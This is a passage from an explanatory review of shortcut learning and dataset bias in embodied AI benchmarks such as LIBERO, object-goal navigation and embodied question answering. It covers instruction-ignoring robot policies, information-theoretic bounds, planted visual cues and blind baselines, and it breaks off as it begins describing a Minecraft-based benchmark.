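# Shortcuts in embodied AI benchmarks: dataset bias, simulated scenes and held-out environments

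## What embodied benchmarks measure and what counts as a shortcut

Embodied AI is the study of agents, such as robot arms, household robots and self-driving cars, that perceive a scene through a body or a camera and act in it. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually in a simulated scene, with an automatic check for success. People take a high score as evidence of an ability, such as understanding instructions. But an agent can often score well without the ability by using a shortcut, which means exploiting regularities of the scenes, the questions or the simulator.

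For example, a simulated robot arm had learned to carry out the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm still moved toward the salad dressing along almost the same path. The standard test would never expose this, because it always supplies the proper instruction and records a success when the dressing ends up in the basket.

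### How an embodied benchmark works

A simulator is a program that renders what the agent's camera would see and computes what happens when the agent moves or touches something. Designers either assemble its scenes from 3D models or scan real rooms and buildings. According to *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), assembled scenes have cleanly separated objects with movable joints, while scans look more like the real world but take far more resources to make. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists other parts of a benchmark, including task templates, demonstrations, success conditions and evaluation scripts. People design each of these, so each can contain a pattern that nobody intended.

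An episode is one attempt at one task from one starting state. The agent receives an observation, typically a camera image, and in many benchmarks an instruction in words. Its policy, a function that is usually a trained network, maps these inputs to an action. The simulator computes the result and returns a new observation, and this repeats until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps. The success rate is the share of episodes that an automatic check marks as completed.

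The check for success can be very simple. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes PointNav, a navigation task in which the agent has to reach a given coordinate in a building. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or issue the command Done. It succeeds if it issues Done within 0.2 metres of the goal and within 500 steps. Another metric gives less credit for a roundabout path.

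A benchmark also needs a split, which divides scenes, objects, instructions or tasks into training and test sets. PointNav tests agents in held-out environments, meaning buildings that were absent from training. Other benchmarks test in the training scenes and vary something else, or vary very little. The choice matters because a score can show generalisation only to things that the split held back.

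Four kinds of benchmark recur in research on shortcuts. In embodied question answering, an agent moves through a scene to answer a question about it. In instruction-following navigation, the agent must follow a route or complete an errand described in words. Deitke and colleagues give the example of rinsing an egg and putting it in the microwave, from the household benchmark ALFRED. In driving benchmarks, a policy must steer a car through traffic or plan its path. In tabletop manipulation, a robot arm must pick up, move, open or switch on things within its reach.

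### LIBERO

The salad-dressing task comes from LIBERO, a tabletop benchmark. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and researchers measure what it carries over and what it forgets. They generated 130 tasks and recorded 50 demonstrations of each, with people steering the simulated arm. Most papers that use LIBERO today instead fine-tune a vision-language-action model (VLA) on its demonstrations and report the model's success rate as a sign of how capable it is. A VLA is a policy that extends a vision-language model and learns from robot demonstrations to output actions.

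These papers usually report four suites of ten tasks each. The step limits in the table come from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026).

| Suite | What the ten tasks ask for | Step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate; there are two identical bowls, which differ only in where they stand | 220 |
| Object | Pick up and place one particular object, a different one in each task | 280 |
| Goal | Reach a different goal in each task, with the same objects in the same arrangement | 300 |
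| Long | Complete a longer task with several steps | 520 |

A policy gets 50 episodes per task, so 500 per suite and 2,000 in all. (Liu and colleagues originally ran 20 per task, with up to 600 steps each.)

Each task has a description file that specifies the objects, the region where each one starts, and the goal. Liu and colleagues print the file for "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The bowl starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide, about five centimetres, and always at the same rotation. The cabinet's starting position can vary even less. The goal is that the top drawer is open and the bowl is in it, and the episode ends in success once both conditions hold. This check doesn't use the instruction, so a policy that follows the instruction gets the same mark as one that puts the bowl in the drawer every time it sees this kitchen.

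Zhou and colleagues describe a task by its instruction $l$, visual setting $W$, objects $O$, initial arrangement $R_0$ and success condition $G$. A LIBERO test task keeps $l$, $W$, $O$ and $G$ exactly as they were in training and changes only $R_0$, by amounts they call too subtle to see. So in its usual form LIBERO has no held-out environment or instruction.

LIBERO is nonetheless the most common benchmark in the field. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 arXiv papers from March 2026 that report LIBERO results, and they treat the count as a lower bound because they did not search every index. The scores leave little room for improvement. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), collects results between 97.1% and 98.6%, some from models with no pretraining on robot data.

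An experiment in the original LIBERO paper hints at how little such a score may require. Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded instruction with the encoding of a bare label such as "Task 5", and their learner did no worse on the Long suite. Forward transfer, their measure of how well and how quickly the learner picks up a new task, was 0.50 with the label and 0.48 with the instruction, a difference within the noise. The learner seems to have used the instruction as little more than a label for the task.

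In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) tested a program that computes actions directly from recorded demonstrations, without training a policy. At each step, it finds the 13 moments most similar to the current one, each from a different demonstration, and executes a weighted average of the actions that followed. It succeeds in 91.7% of LIBERO episodes, while the best VLA they compared it with succeeds in 97.7%.

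However, their program does need the instruction, since its success rate falls by 27.1 percentage points without it. This fits the design of the suites. All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene and differ only in the instruction, so a policy must use the instruction to do well there, even if only as a label. Where the scene is enough to identify the task, as it apparently is in the salad-dressing case, a policy can ignore the instruction without lowering its success rate.

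### Where shortcuts come from

A shortcut is a way to reach a benchmark score without the ability people use the benchmark to measure. (Jiang and colleagues apply the word to the policy that takes such a route, with nearly the same meaning.) Whether a method is a shortcut therefore depends on the ability in question. Looking up demonstrations is a good way to repeat demonstrated tasks, but it becomes a shortcut when people treat the LIBERO score as evidence that a policy understands language or copes with new situations. Those claims go well beyond the questions about transfer and forgetting that Liu and colleagues built the suites to study.

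Shortcuts in embodied benchmarks have three main sources:

- Regularities of questions and answers. If nearly every question that begins in a certain way has the answer "yes", an agent can answer it without looking at anything.
- Regularities of scenes and layouts. An object may always stand in about the same place, or a certain room may always go with a certain task, so that recognising the room is enough.
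- Flaws of the simulator or the success check. Some navigation simulators let an agent that bumps into a wall slide along it, which a real robot does not do. Deitke and colleagues report that the PointNav organisers changed the collision and sliding settings in 2020, among other things, after research on how well simulated scores predict performance on a real robot.

A shortcut produces a misleading score only when two separate things go wrong. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show both with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: using shape, using location, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network used location.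 This is a training failure, because the biased data did not single out the intended rule and the network learned a wrong one. The type of network also matters, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut.

The evaluation fails because of its test pictures. New pictures with the same placement of stars and moons as the training pictures are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same range of conditions. All three rules do well on such pictures, so no amount of testing on them will distinguish the rules. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and location, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

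The training failure and the evaluation failure can each occur without the other. A policy may learn a wrong rule and fail the test because of it, or learn the right rule and pass a test that a policy using the wrong rule would also pass. More varied demonstrations help with the training failure, but fixing the evaluation failure requires a different test. LIBERO's standard test is vulnerable to the evaluation failure whatever a policy has learned, because it is so close to the training tasks.

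### Dataset bias before embodied AI

Computer vision went through a similar argument earlier. In 2011, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, by Torralba and Efros, tested whether a simple classifier could tell which of twelve well-known image datasets a picture came from. With 1,000 training pictures from each dataset, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added data. The classifier could still tell datasets apart when the pictures were cropped to show only cars. It was right 61% of the time across five datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another tended to show racing cars.

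To test whether object recognition depends on a dataset's recognisable signature, Torralba and Efros also trained on one dataset and tested on the others. For cars, average precision (a standard accuracy measure) fell from 53.4% on the home dataset to 27.5% on the others. Some of the differences reflect how hard each test set is. For example, person classifiers trained on the PASCAL dataset scored higher on the other datasets (27.1%) than on their own (20.7%). Still, the overall fall is large, and Torralba and Efros attributed it to how people select pictures, how photographers frame objects, how labellers define categories, and what each dataset includes as examples of "not a car". They also warned of "creeping overfitting", in which a field's methods slowly adapt to the quirks of one dataset.

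Visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a written question about a photograph, is closer to the embodied case. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out that in the standard dataset, always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87%, without using the picture or the rest of the question. "Tennis" is right for 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". This is partly because the people who wrote the questions could see the picture and only asked about a clock tower when there was one. The problem was worst for question types like these, but it affected the dataset as a whole. A blind model, which gets only the question, scored 48.21% overall, against 60.36% for the best model with access to the pictures.

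Goyal and colleagues responded by having workers look through 24 similar pictures for one that gives the same question a different answer. A blind model gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair, so it must get at least one wrong. The best model, trained on the original data, dropped to 54.22% on the balanced test, then recovered to 59.14% after training on the full balanced set. The blind model still scored 43.01%, because it can get half marks by answering correctly for one picture in each pair.

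*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) re-split the data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The training data are still biased, but a model that has only learned to say "white" whenever a question asks for a colour now fails the test.

### What a shortcut proves about a score

Jiang and colleagues found that a small probe, a deliberately limited model with no language encoder, comes within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four LIBERO suites. They point out that this does not show that the top-scoring large models understand no language. They compare the situation to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing is not evidence that someone can drive, but many of the people who pass may be good drivers.

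A high score $S$ is evidence that an agent has an ability $A$ to the extent that $P(S \mid A)$ exceeds $P(S \mid \text{not } A)$. Discovering a shortcut should raise our estimate of $P(S \mid \text{not } A)$, which makes a high score weaker evidence of the ability. It gives us no reason to think that fewer agents have the ability than we thought before.

It is less clear how much to raise the estimate. Jiang and colleagues hold that a score is evidence of a capability only if every policy that reaches it has the capability, so one counterexample is enough to reject the score as evidence. On the probabilistic view, it also matters how likely ordinary training is to produce a policy that uses the shortcut. A probe that researchers tuned to find a shortcut can prove that one exists, but not whether a typical VLA uses it.

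Finding out whether a policy relies on a shortcut requires an experiment on that policy, such as replacing its instruction with random letters. The result may not carry over to other tasks. A policy that ignores its instruction in the salad-dressing scene might still need it in the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene.

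## Why a policy learns a shortcut when the training data allow it

The instruction matters in the Goal suite and not in the salad-dressing scene because the two scenes give away different amounts about the task. Information theory offers a way to measure this. Pick a random moment from the training data, and let $O$ be the observation, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the action that the demonstrator took. The conditional entropy $H(L \mid O)$ is the average uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, that remains for someone who has seen the observation. If every scene comes with only one instruction, it is zero. The conditional mutual information $I(A;L \mid O)$ is how much the instruction improves a prediction of the action that already uses the observation:

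$$I(A;L \mid O) = H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O,L) = H(L \mid O) - H(L \mid O,A) \le H(L \mid O)$$

The last step holds because $H(L \mid O,A)$ cannot be negative. So when the scene determines the instruction, the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the scene already provides. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "information collapse" and attributes it to the way people collect robot data, with an operator repeating one task many times in a fixed scene.

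In imitation training, a policy that gets both the observation $O$ and the instruction $L$ can reduce its loss in predicting the action $A$ to $H(A \mid O,L)$, while a vision-only policy can reduce it to $H(A \mid O)$. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point out that these two minimums differ by at most $H(L \mid O)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the observation is known. If that is zero, a policy that ignores language can be optimal on the training data, and on any test that pairs scenes and instructions in the same way.

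### Ten scenes or one

Suppose a benchmark has ten scenes with one task each. Then $H(L \mid O) = 0$, and a vision-only policy can recognise the scene, do the task that belongs to it and score up to 100%. Now suppose it has one scene with ten equally common tasks. Then $H(L \mid O) = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. Whatever the vision-only policy does, it matches the request one time in ten, so it scores 10% at best (assuming it has time for only one task per episode). For a mixture of scenes, the ceiling is

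$$\sum_o p(o)\,\max_l\, p(l \mid o),$$

which is the share of episodes a policy gets right by always doing the most common task in each scene.

LIBERO contains both cases, and the scores are close to these ceilings. Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on all four suites with the instruction hidden and compared it with the same model trained normally.

| Suite | Success with the instruction | Success without it |
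|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different policy. Removing language reduced success from 95.8% to 9.2% on Goal, but by at most 11.2 percentage points on the other suites. On RoboTwin 2.0, another manipulation benchmark in which each scene identifies its task, removing language raised success by about 2.7 percentage points.

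*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the entropy of the task given the starting scene is 0.880 bits across the four LIBERO suites. Nearly all of this comes from the Goal suite, which has an entropy of 3.32 bits and, as one of four suites, contributes a quarter of that, or 0.83 bits. A single pair of tasks sharing a scene would account for the remaining 0.05 bits.

Guo and colleagues then built a benchmark, RoboFollow, with 75 training tasks in only six starting scenes, which raises the entropy to 3.782 bits. On familiar tasks, the VLA π0.5 completes 80% to 100% of episodes, depending on the type of scene. With an empty instruction, it completes less than 10%. But when they kept the layout and combined familiar words into new instructions, completion ranged from 0% to 58%. So data that make the instruction necessary prevent a policy from ignoring it, but the policy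 can still learn each instruction as a label without understanding it.

### The same argument in Bayesian form

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule, where lower-case letters stand for a particular action, observation and instruction:

$$P(a \mid l,o) \propto P(a \mid o) \times P(l \mid o,a)$$

The first factor, $P(a \mid o)$, is how likely an action is in this scene before anyone gives an instruction. The second, $P(l \mid o,a)$, is how likely it is that the instruction was $l$, given that the demonstrator took action $a$ in this scene. It favours actions that fit the instruction. At the start of a Goal episode, the first factor spreads its probability over ten behaviours, and the second rules out the wrong ones. In a scene with one task, every demonstrated action came with the same instruction, so the second factor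 always equals 1 and the action probabilities depend only on the first.

The formula leaves out a constant, $1/P(l \mid o)$. If an instruction never occurred in a scene, then $P(l \mid o) = 0$ and the formula is undefined. The demonstrations don't show what to do when someone asks for the soup in a scene where every demonstrator picked up the salad dressing. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, from such requests. A policy's response to them depends on how it generalises, which can vary with the network, its pretraining and the training procedure.

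### What the argument leaves open

The redundancy argument therefore doesn't establish which policy a model will learn. When the mutual information is zero, a policy that looks for the object named in the instruction can fit the data as well as one that recognises the scene. Lian and colleagues write that information collapse theoretically prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures, but the bound describes the data, not how the model learns from them. Xu and colleagues argue that training will produce the vision-only policy because it is simpler. That may often be true, but it needs to be tested by experiment.

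The bound is also on the loss, and a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in success. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the instruction from one randomly chosen frame of a demonstration. They estimated $H(L \mid O)$ at $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ for LIBERO data with ten instructions, and at only 0.072 for a more varied dataset of their own. Each scene in that dataset holds four random objects, and the target is chosen from them at random, so the first frame leaves about two bits of uncertainty about which object to pick up. The estimate is probably so low because it averages over all frames, and most show the arm already approaching or carrying the target. A vision-only policy can predict the action well in those frames and still go for the wrong object at the start.

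A result from Lian and colleagues fits this reading. On two large collections of real-robot demonstrations, their vision-only model reached a loss of 0.13, which they call comparable to the full model's 0.08. But it almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, which tests policies in simulated versions of real robot setups, while a standard model of the same design succeeded 55.2% of the time.

### Planting a cue in simulated houses

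Researchers can test whether training favours a shortcut by planting one and then removing it. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) did this with wall colours in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*. In object-goal navigation, an agent has 500 steps to find a named type of object, such as a bed, in a house. Hoftijzer and colleagues used computer-generated houses with three rooms: a kitchen with red walls, a living room with blue walls and a bedroom with green walls. Each room held three of the nine possible targets, so the fridge, for example, was always in the kitchen. They also made all objects of a type look identical and removed windows and wall decorations, so that wall colour was the only aspect of appearance that would later change.

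This agent needs the name of its target, but it can identify a kitchen by the wall colour, so it doesn't need to recognise one by what is in it.

Hoftijzer and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning in 20 such houses. In five new layouts with the familiar colours, it found the target in 68% of episodes. When they changed only the wall colour of the target's room, success fell to 30%, and a score that also rewards short paths fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

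The agent's mistakes also suggest that it relied on wall colour. It succeeded least often when the colour associated with the target's room appeared in a different room, and those episodes were also shorter. In one example, the agent needed to search the bedroom but went to a living room with green walls, saw the sofa and ended the episode there. When no room had the expected colour, the agent explored much more of the house before it gave up. General confusion about unfamiliar images would not explain this difference.

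Hoftijzer and colleagues' remedy uses CLIP, the model that processes the agent's camera images. CLIP represents pictures and phrases as vectors in a shared space. They took the difference between the vectors for two phrases, such as "blue wall" and "red wall", and added a multiple of it to the vector for the camera image. This should make the vector for a living room with blue walls resemble the vector for one with red walls. At every training step they picked one of the six possible differences at random, so the agent could no longer rely on wall colour.

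The remedy had to be added to a different version of the agent. Without it, that version's success fell from 45% to 14% when the target's room changed colour. With it, success fell only from 39% to 30%. The remedy therefore lowers success by six points in familiar houses and raises it by sixteen in changed ones. It also requires someone who has already noticed the cue and can describe it in words.

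Because Hoftijzer and colleagues controlled everything else, their experiment shows that the wall colour caused the drop in success. Ordinary tests in new scenes rarely show the cause, since those scenes usually differ from the training scenes in many ways. But the researchers chose a perfect correlation and few training houses, so their result can't be used to estimate how often real benchmarks contain a cue this strong, which requires inspecting real data.

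### How pooled robot data create cues

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) inspected the training data in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes that developers use to pretrain many VLAs. Its sub-datasets come from separate recording efforts, each with its own scenes, cameras and often its own robot. They found that the images within a sub-dataset vary much less than those in ordinary vision datasets, and that the sub-datasets barely overlap. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the pool's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset.

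Xing and colleagues call this fragmentation, and it can produce an unplanned cue. The background or camera angle shows which sub-dataset a picture came from, which narrows down the task. They asked three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another. Cues can also arise within a sub-dataset. In one from Berkeley, the background changed over time as people moved about, and so did the robot's task.

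Their theoretical result describes how strong such a cue is. Let $u$ be a factor that matters for the task, such as the position of an object, and $v$ one that doesn't, such as the camera viewpoint. Suppose that two equally large sub-datasets have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each. Then

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

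Here $\bar I$ is a normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1, so the viewpoint determines the position. If each has four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints, $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is 8 bits and $\bar I$ is one third.

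More variety weakens the cue without removing it. The mutual information before normalising, $I(u,v)$, is one bit in both examples, because the viewpoint still shows which sub-dataset a picture belongs to. In the first example that bit determines the position, while in the second it only narrows eight positions down to four.

A second result covers sub-datasets that share some values:

$$\bar I(u,v) \le \frac{4-C_{\text{interleave}}}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4-C_{\text{interleave}}}$$

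$C_{\text{interleave}}$ measures how much of the data falls on shared values. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap, where the bound becomes zero. However, the proof only works if both sub-datasets use the shared values equally often. Suppose that both contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints, but the first position and the first viewpoint each appear 90% of the time in one sub-dataset and only 10% of the time in the other. The overlap is complete, so the bound is zero, yet $\bar I$ is 0.32. In practice, two laboratories therefore need to have some episodes in common and to record them in similar proportions.

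Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO's Spatial suite. They trained three policies on two sub-datasets, each pairing a different range of camera viewpoints with its own bowl positions, then swapped the pairings at test time. All three policies initially relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Each had at least some success when the viewpoints within each sub-dataset were more varied or the two ranges were closer together.

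More varied viewpoints could also hurt performance. When Xing and colleagues gave every task its own viewpoint, raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, one policy's success rate on the swapped pairings dropped to zero. Each viewpoint now identified a single task, which made it a more precise cue.

They then fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real arm. Two objects lay on the table in every demonstration. One camera recorded every demonstration in which the arm moved the first object, and a second camera recorded those in which it moved the other. When the instruction and camera were paired differently than in training, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials. Human raters gave a shortcut score of 1 for clearly doing the wrong task, 0.5 for unclear behaviour and 0 for trying to follow the instruction, and the policy averaged 0.6.

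Adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded by both cameras, raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0. Only one camera still recorded each of the first two tasks, but each camera view now appeared with two possible tasks, so the policy needed the instruction to choose between them, as the redundancy argument implies. In another version, Xing and colleagues used an image generator to show each demonstration from the other camera's viewpoint, which gave 55% success and a shortcut score of 0.15. The effect is large, although each condition had only about ten trials and the third object also added training data.

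### Why the same data can produce different policies

Xing and colleagues made the shortcut appear and disappear by changing the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) kept the data the same and changed the model. They used two Spatial tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint, and tested the policies with the viewpoints swapped. They counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl position originally paired with that viewpoint.

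π0 and π0.5 both took the shortcut to some extent, but SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, never did. Gerigk and colleagues then replaced the vision-language model inside SmolVLA and kept the rest of the design. With PaliGemma, the model that π0 uses, it became the most prone to the shortcut of all the SmolVLA variants. With Qwen2.5-VL, which has the best average score on general vision-language benchmarks of the models they tried, it also took the shortcut often. So a dataset can make a shortcut available, but whether a policy takes it depends on the model too, and a model's general ability doesn't predict the outcome.

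Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found something similar in LIBERO without planting anything. They borrowed a method from research on human perception: making two cues disagree to see which one prevails. They started an episode in the scene of one task, gave the policy the instruction for another task that was possible there, and recorded which task it completed first. They also tried degraded instructions, including random letters and an empty string.

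Their first policy, the open-source VLA OpenVLA-OFT, completed the instructed task in 97% of these episodes on Goal. On Object, where the layout gives away the task, it completed the instructed task in 0% to 1% of episodes and the scene's original task in 97% to 100%. These figures come from separate versions trained on each suite, but a single version trained on all four suites followed the instruction 98% of the time on Goal and never on Object. With an unreadable instruction, that version succeeded in 10% of Goal episodes, 82% to 86% of Spatial episodes and 100% of Object episodes.

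The two swaps aren't equally hard, though. All ten Goal instructions occur in the same scene during training, so an episode with a swapped instruction is nearly the same as an ordinary test episode. The 97% shows that the policy uses the instruction to choose among tasks it already knows, not that it could follow a new one. On Object, the swap pairs a layout with an instruction that never accompanied it in training. But clumsiness in an unfamiliar situation can't explain the failures, because the policy carried out the wrong task almost perfectly.

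π0.5 behaved the same way on Goal, where it also obeyed 97% of the time. On Object, however, it completed the instructed task in 28% of the swapped episodes, the scene's original task in 30%, and neither in the remaining 42%. Unreadable instructions lowered its success there to between 62% and 72%. So it had come to depend on an instruction that was redundant in the fine-tuning data. This contradicts the strong claim that redundancy prevents a policy from learning to use language. It's entirely consistent with the weaker claim that using language and ignoring it tie on the training data. π0.5 seems to have landed somewhere in between, and it often fails when the two cues disagree.

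Xie and Alanwar also tried to create a shortcut on Goal. They painted a coloured square in the corner of the main camera image in every training frame, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks so that the image identified the task. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy still followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. The policy had not learned the cue, since it completed the task that the square indicated only 7% to 8% of the time when the instruction was unreadable.

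Their explanation is that OpenVLA, the model they fine-tuned, had already learned to use instructions in pretraining, so it could fit the demonstrations using the instruction before the square became useful. This may be right, but π0 had also been pretrained with instructions, and it still learned the viewpoint cue in the experiments by Xing and colleagues. The size of the cue may also matter. The square covered one sixty-fourth of the image, while a new viewpoint changes almost all of it. Xing and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model, training initially puts more weight on cues whose values differ more between sub-datasets, which would favour viewpoints over small squares. Repeating the experiment with larger squares, or with a model that has no pretraining on instructions, would help to separate the two explanations.

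## Answering questions about a scene without seeing it

In the LIBERO experiments, policies often relied on the scene and ignored the instructions. In embodied question answering, a model can instead ignore the scene, because it can often guess the answer from the question alone. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task, which places an agent at a random spot in a simulated house and asks it a question such as "What color is the car?" The agent has a camera but no map, so it must work out where a car might be, go there, stop and choose an answer. A blind model answers the same question immediately, without seeing the house. The difference between their scores shows how much the agent gained by exploring.

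### How templates skew the answers

Das and colleagues generated their questions with a program. For the template "What room is the X located in?", the program lists all objects in a house, keeps those that occur exactly once, and replaces X with each name. It takes the answer from the labels in the 3D model. The first version of the dataset, EQA v1, has four templates, which cover the room an object is in, the colour of an object, the colour of an object in a named room, and what is on, above, below or next to an object.

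This method produces thousands of questions with little effort, but the answers reflect regularities in the houses. People furnished these houses with an online interior design tool, and they put refrigerators in kitchens, so asking where the refrigerator is in a hundred houses would produce the same answer almost every time.

Das and colleagues expected this and filtered the questions. If a question has $k$ different answers across the houses, and answer $i$ is correct in a share $p_i$ of them, its normalised entropy is

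$$\bar H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log k}$$

This measure is 1 when all answers are equally common and approaches 0 when one answer dominates. Das and colleagues dropped every question that had a value below 0.5 or that appeared in fewer than four houses.

That threshold is lenient, since a question with two possible answers passes even if one of them is right in 88% of houses. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering*, a 2019 successor in which every question has two possible answers, raised the threshold to 0.9. Even then, a model that always gives the more common answer to a question can be right 68% of the time.

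### The blindfold study

In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) measured how much bias the filter had left in EQA v1. One of their blind models looks up the question in the training set and gives the most common answer. Another averages the vectors of the words in the question, ignoring their order, and passes the result to a linear classifier. They also trained only the question-reading part of PACMAN, the agent that Das and colleagues had built.

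The table compares these models with agents that navigate. NMC is a later agent that splits the search into subgoals.

| Model | Accuracy from 10 steps away | Accuracy from 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| NMC, the best navigating agent | 53.58% | 44.32% |
| PACMAN | 50.21% | 40.76% |
| Blind: averaged word vectors | 50.34% | 50.34% |
| Blind: most common training answer to the question | 48.45% | 48.45% |
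| Blind: PACMAN's question reader | 46.07% | 46.07% |
| Blind: most common answer overall | 17.15% | 17.15% |

Only NMC beat the best blind model, and only when it started very near the object. From 50 steps away, it scored six points lower. For PACMAN, adding navigation and vision to the question reader raised accuracy by four points at the short distance and lowered it by five at the long one. The agent answers from its last five camera images, so it was probably often looking at the wrong thing.

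Even with better navigation, models would still have answered many questions incorrectly. When Anand and colleagues gave an answering model the last five images from the shortest path to the object, it reached about 56%, only six points above the best blind model. They note that even these images may not show the object from a useful angle.

The filter failed for two reasons. First, the remaining answers were still uneven, with brown, grey and black making up 59% of them according to Anand and colleagues' published counts. Second, all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in training. Das and colleagues tested their agents in held-out environments, but that does not protect against a shortcut that never uses the environment. The blind model did badly where answers varied more and examples were rare, scoring 9% on questions about what is on or next to an object.

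Anand and colleagues concluded that agents at the time could not use what they saw effectively. Thomason and colleagues removed one input at a time from several kinds of agent and also found that blind models were hard to outperform.

### OpenEQA: questions written by people

Templates may have made the questions easy to guess, so the next step was to have people write them. For the 2024 benchmark *OpenEQA*, Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues showed people recorded tours of real homes and offices and asked them to write questions that a user might ask an assistant. Two other people checked each question, and the final set has 1,636 questions about more than 180 places. In the episodic-memory setting, a model answers from the recorded tour. In the active setting, which uses 557 of the questions, an agent has to explore a scan of the building.

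Answers are free text, and a language model grades each one from 1 to 5. If $\sigma_i$ is the grade for question $i$ of $N$, the score is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sigma_i - 1}{4} \times 100\%$$

These grades agree with human grades almost as well as people agree with each other.

The blind baseline is GPT-4 with only the question. It was compared with GPT-4V, a version that also accepts images, and with people.

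| Setting | Blind GPT-4 | GPT-4V | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | 33.5% | 49.6% | 86.8% |
| Active | 35.5% | 41.8% | 85.1% |

Adding images closed 30% of the gap between the blind model and humans in the episodic-memory setting, but only 13% in the active setting. The 6.3-point gain in the active setting is also uncertain, since the two scores have standard errors of 1.7 and 3.2 points.

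Sighted agents often responded that they had seen too little to answer, which the benchmark counts as an error. Majumdar and colleagues therefore replaced each refusal with the blind model's guess. GPT-4V refused at most 12% of the time, but agents in which GPT-4 read written descriptions of the scene refused up to 55% of the time. An agent may therefore score near the blind baseline partly because some of its answers came from the blind model.

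Vision helped most with recognising objects and their attributes and with locating things. It added little on questions about spatial understanding, the state of an object (such as whether a door is open) and functional reasoning (such as how to cool down a room). The agents also scored highest on functional reasoning, with an average of 45.6%. A high score in a category can therefore come mostly from general knowledge, so the margin over the blind model is more informative than the score itself.

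Scores have risen since. *HIMM* (2026), which gives an exploring agent a long-term memory, reports an improvement from 58.3% to 65.6% in the active setting, far above GPT-4V's 41.8% but still well below the human score. These scores may not be directly comparable, because papers don't all use the same questions. *FAST-EQA* (2026), for example, uses a released subset of 184. We would also need a blind score from a current language model to know how much of the rise comes from looking at the scene, since newer models may guess better than GPT-4 did.

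Models still score below humans on newer questions too. On a set of offline questions from *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), humans scored 85.89%, GPT-5.5 57.67% and Claude Opus 4.7 56.61%.

### Asking each question in two places

A blind model can still score well on a dataset in which "yes" and "no" are equally common overall. In *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?*, Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues (2025) imagine a dataset in which every environment contains dogs and none contains cats. If half the questions ask whether there are dogs and half ask whether there are cats, the answers are balanced, but a blind model that has learned to answer "yes" for dogs and "no" for cats gets every question right.

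Their benchmark, PQB-EQA, balances each question separately, as Goyal and colleagues had done for photographs. They built it in the video game Minecraft:

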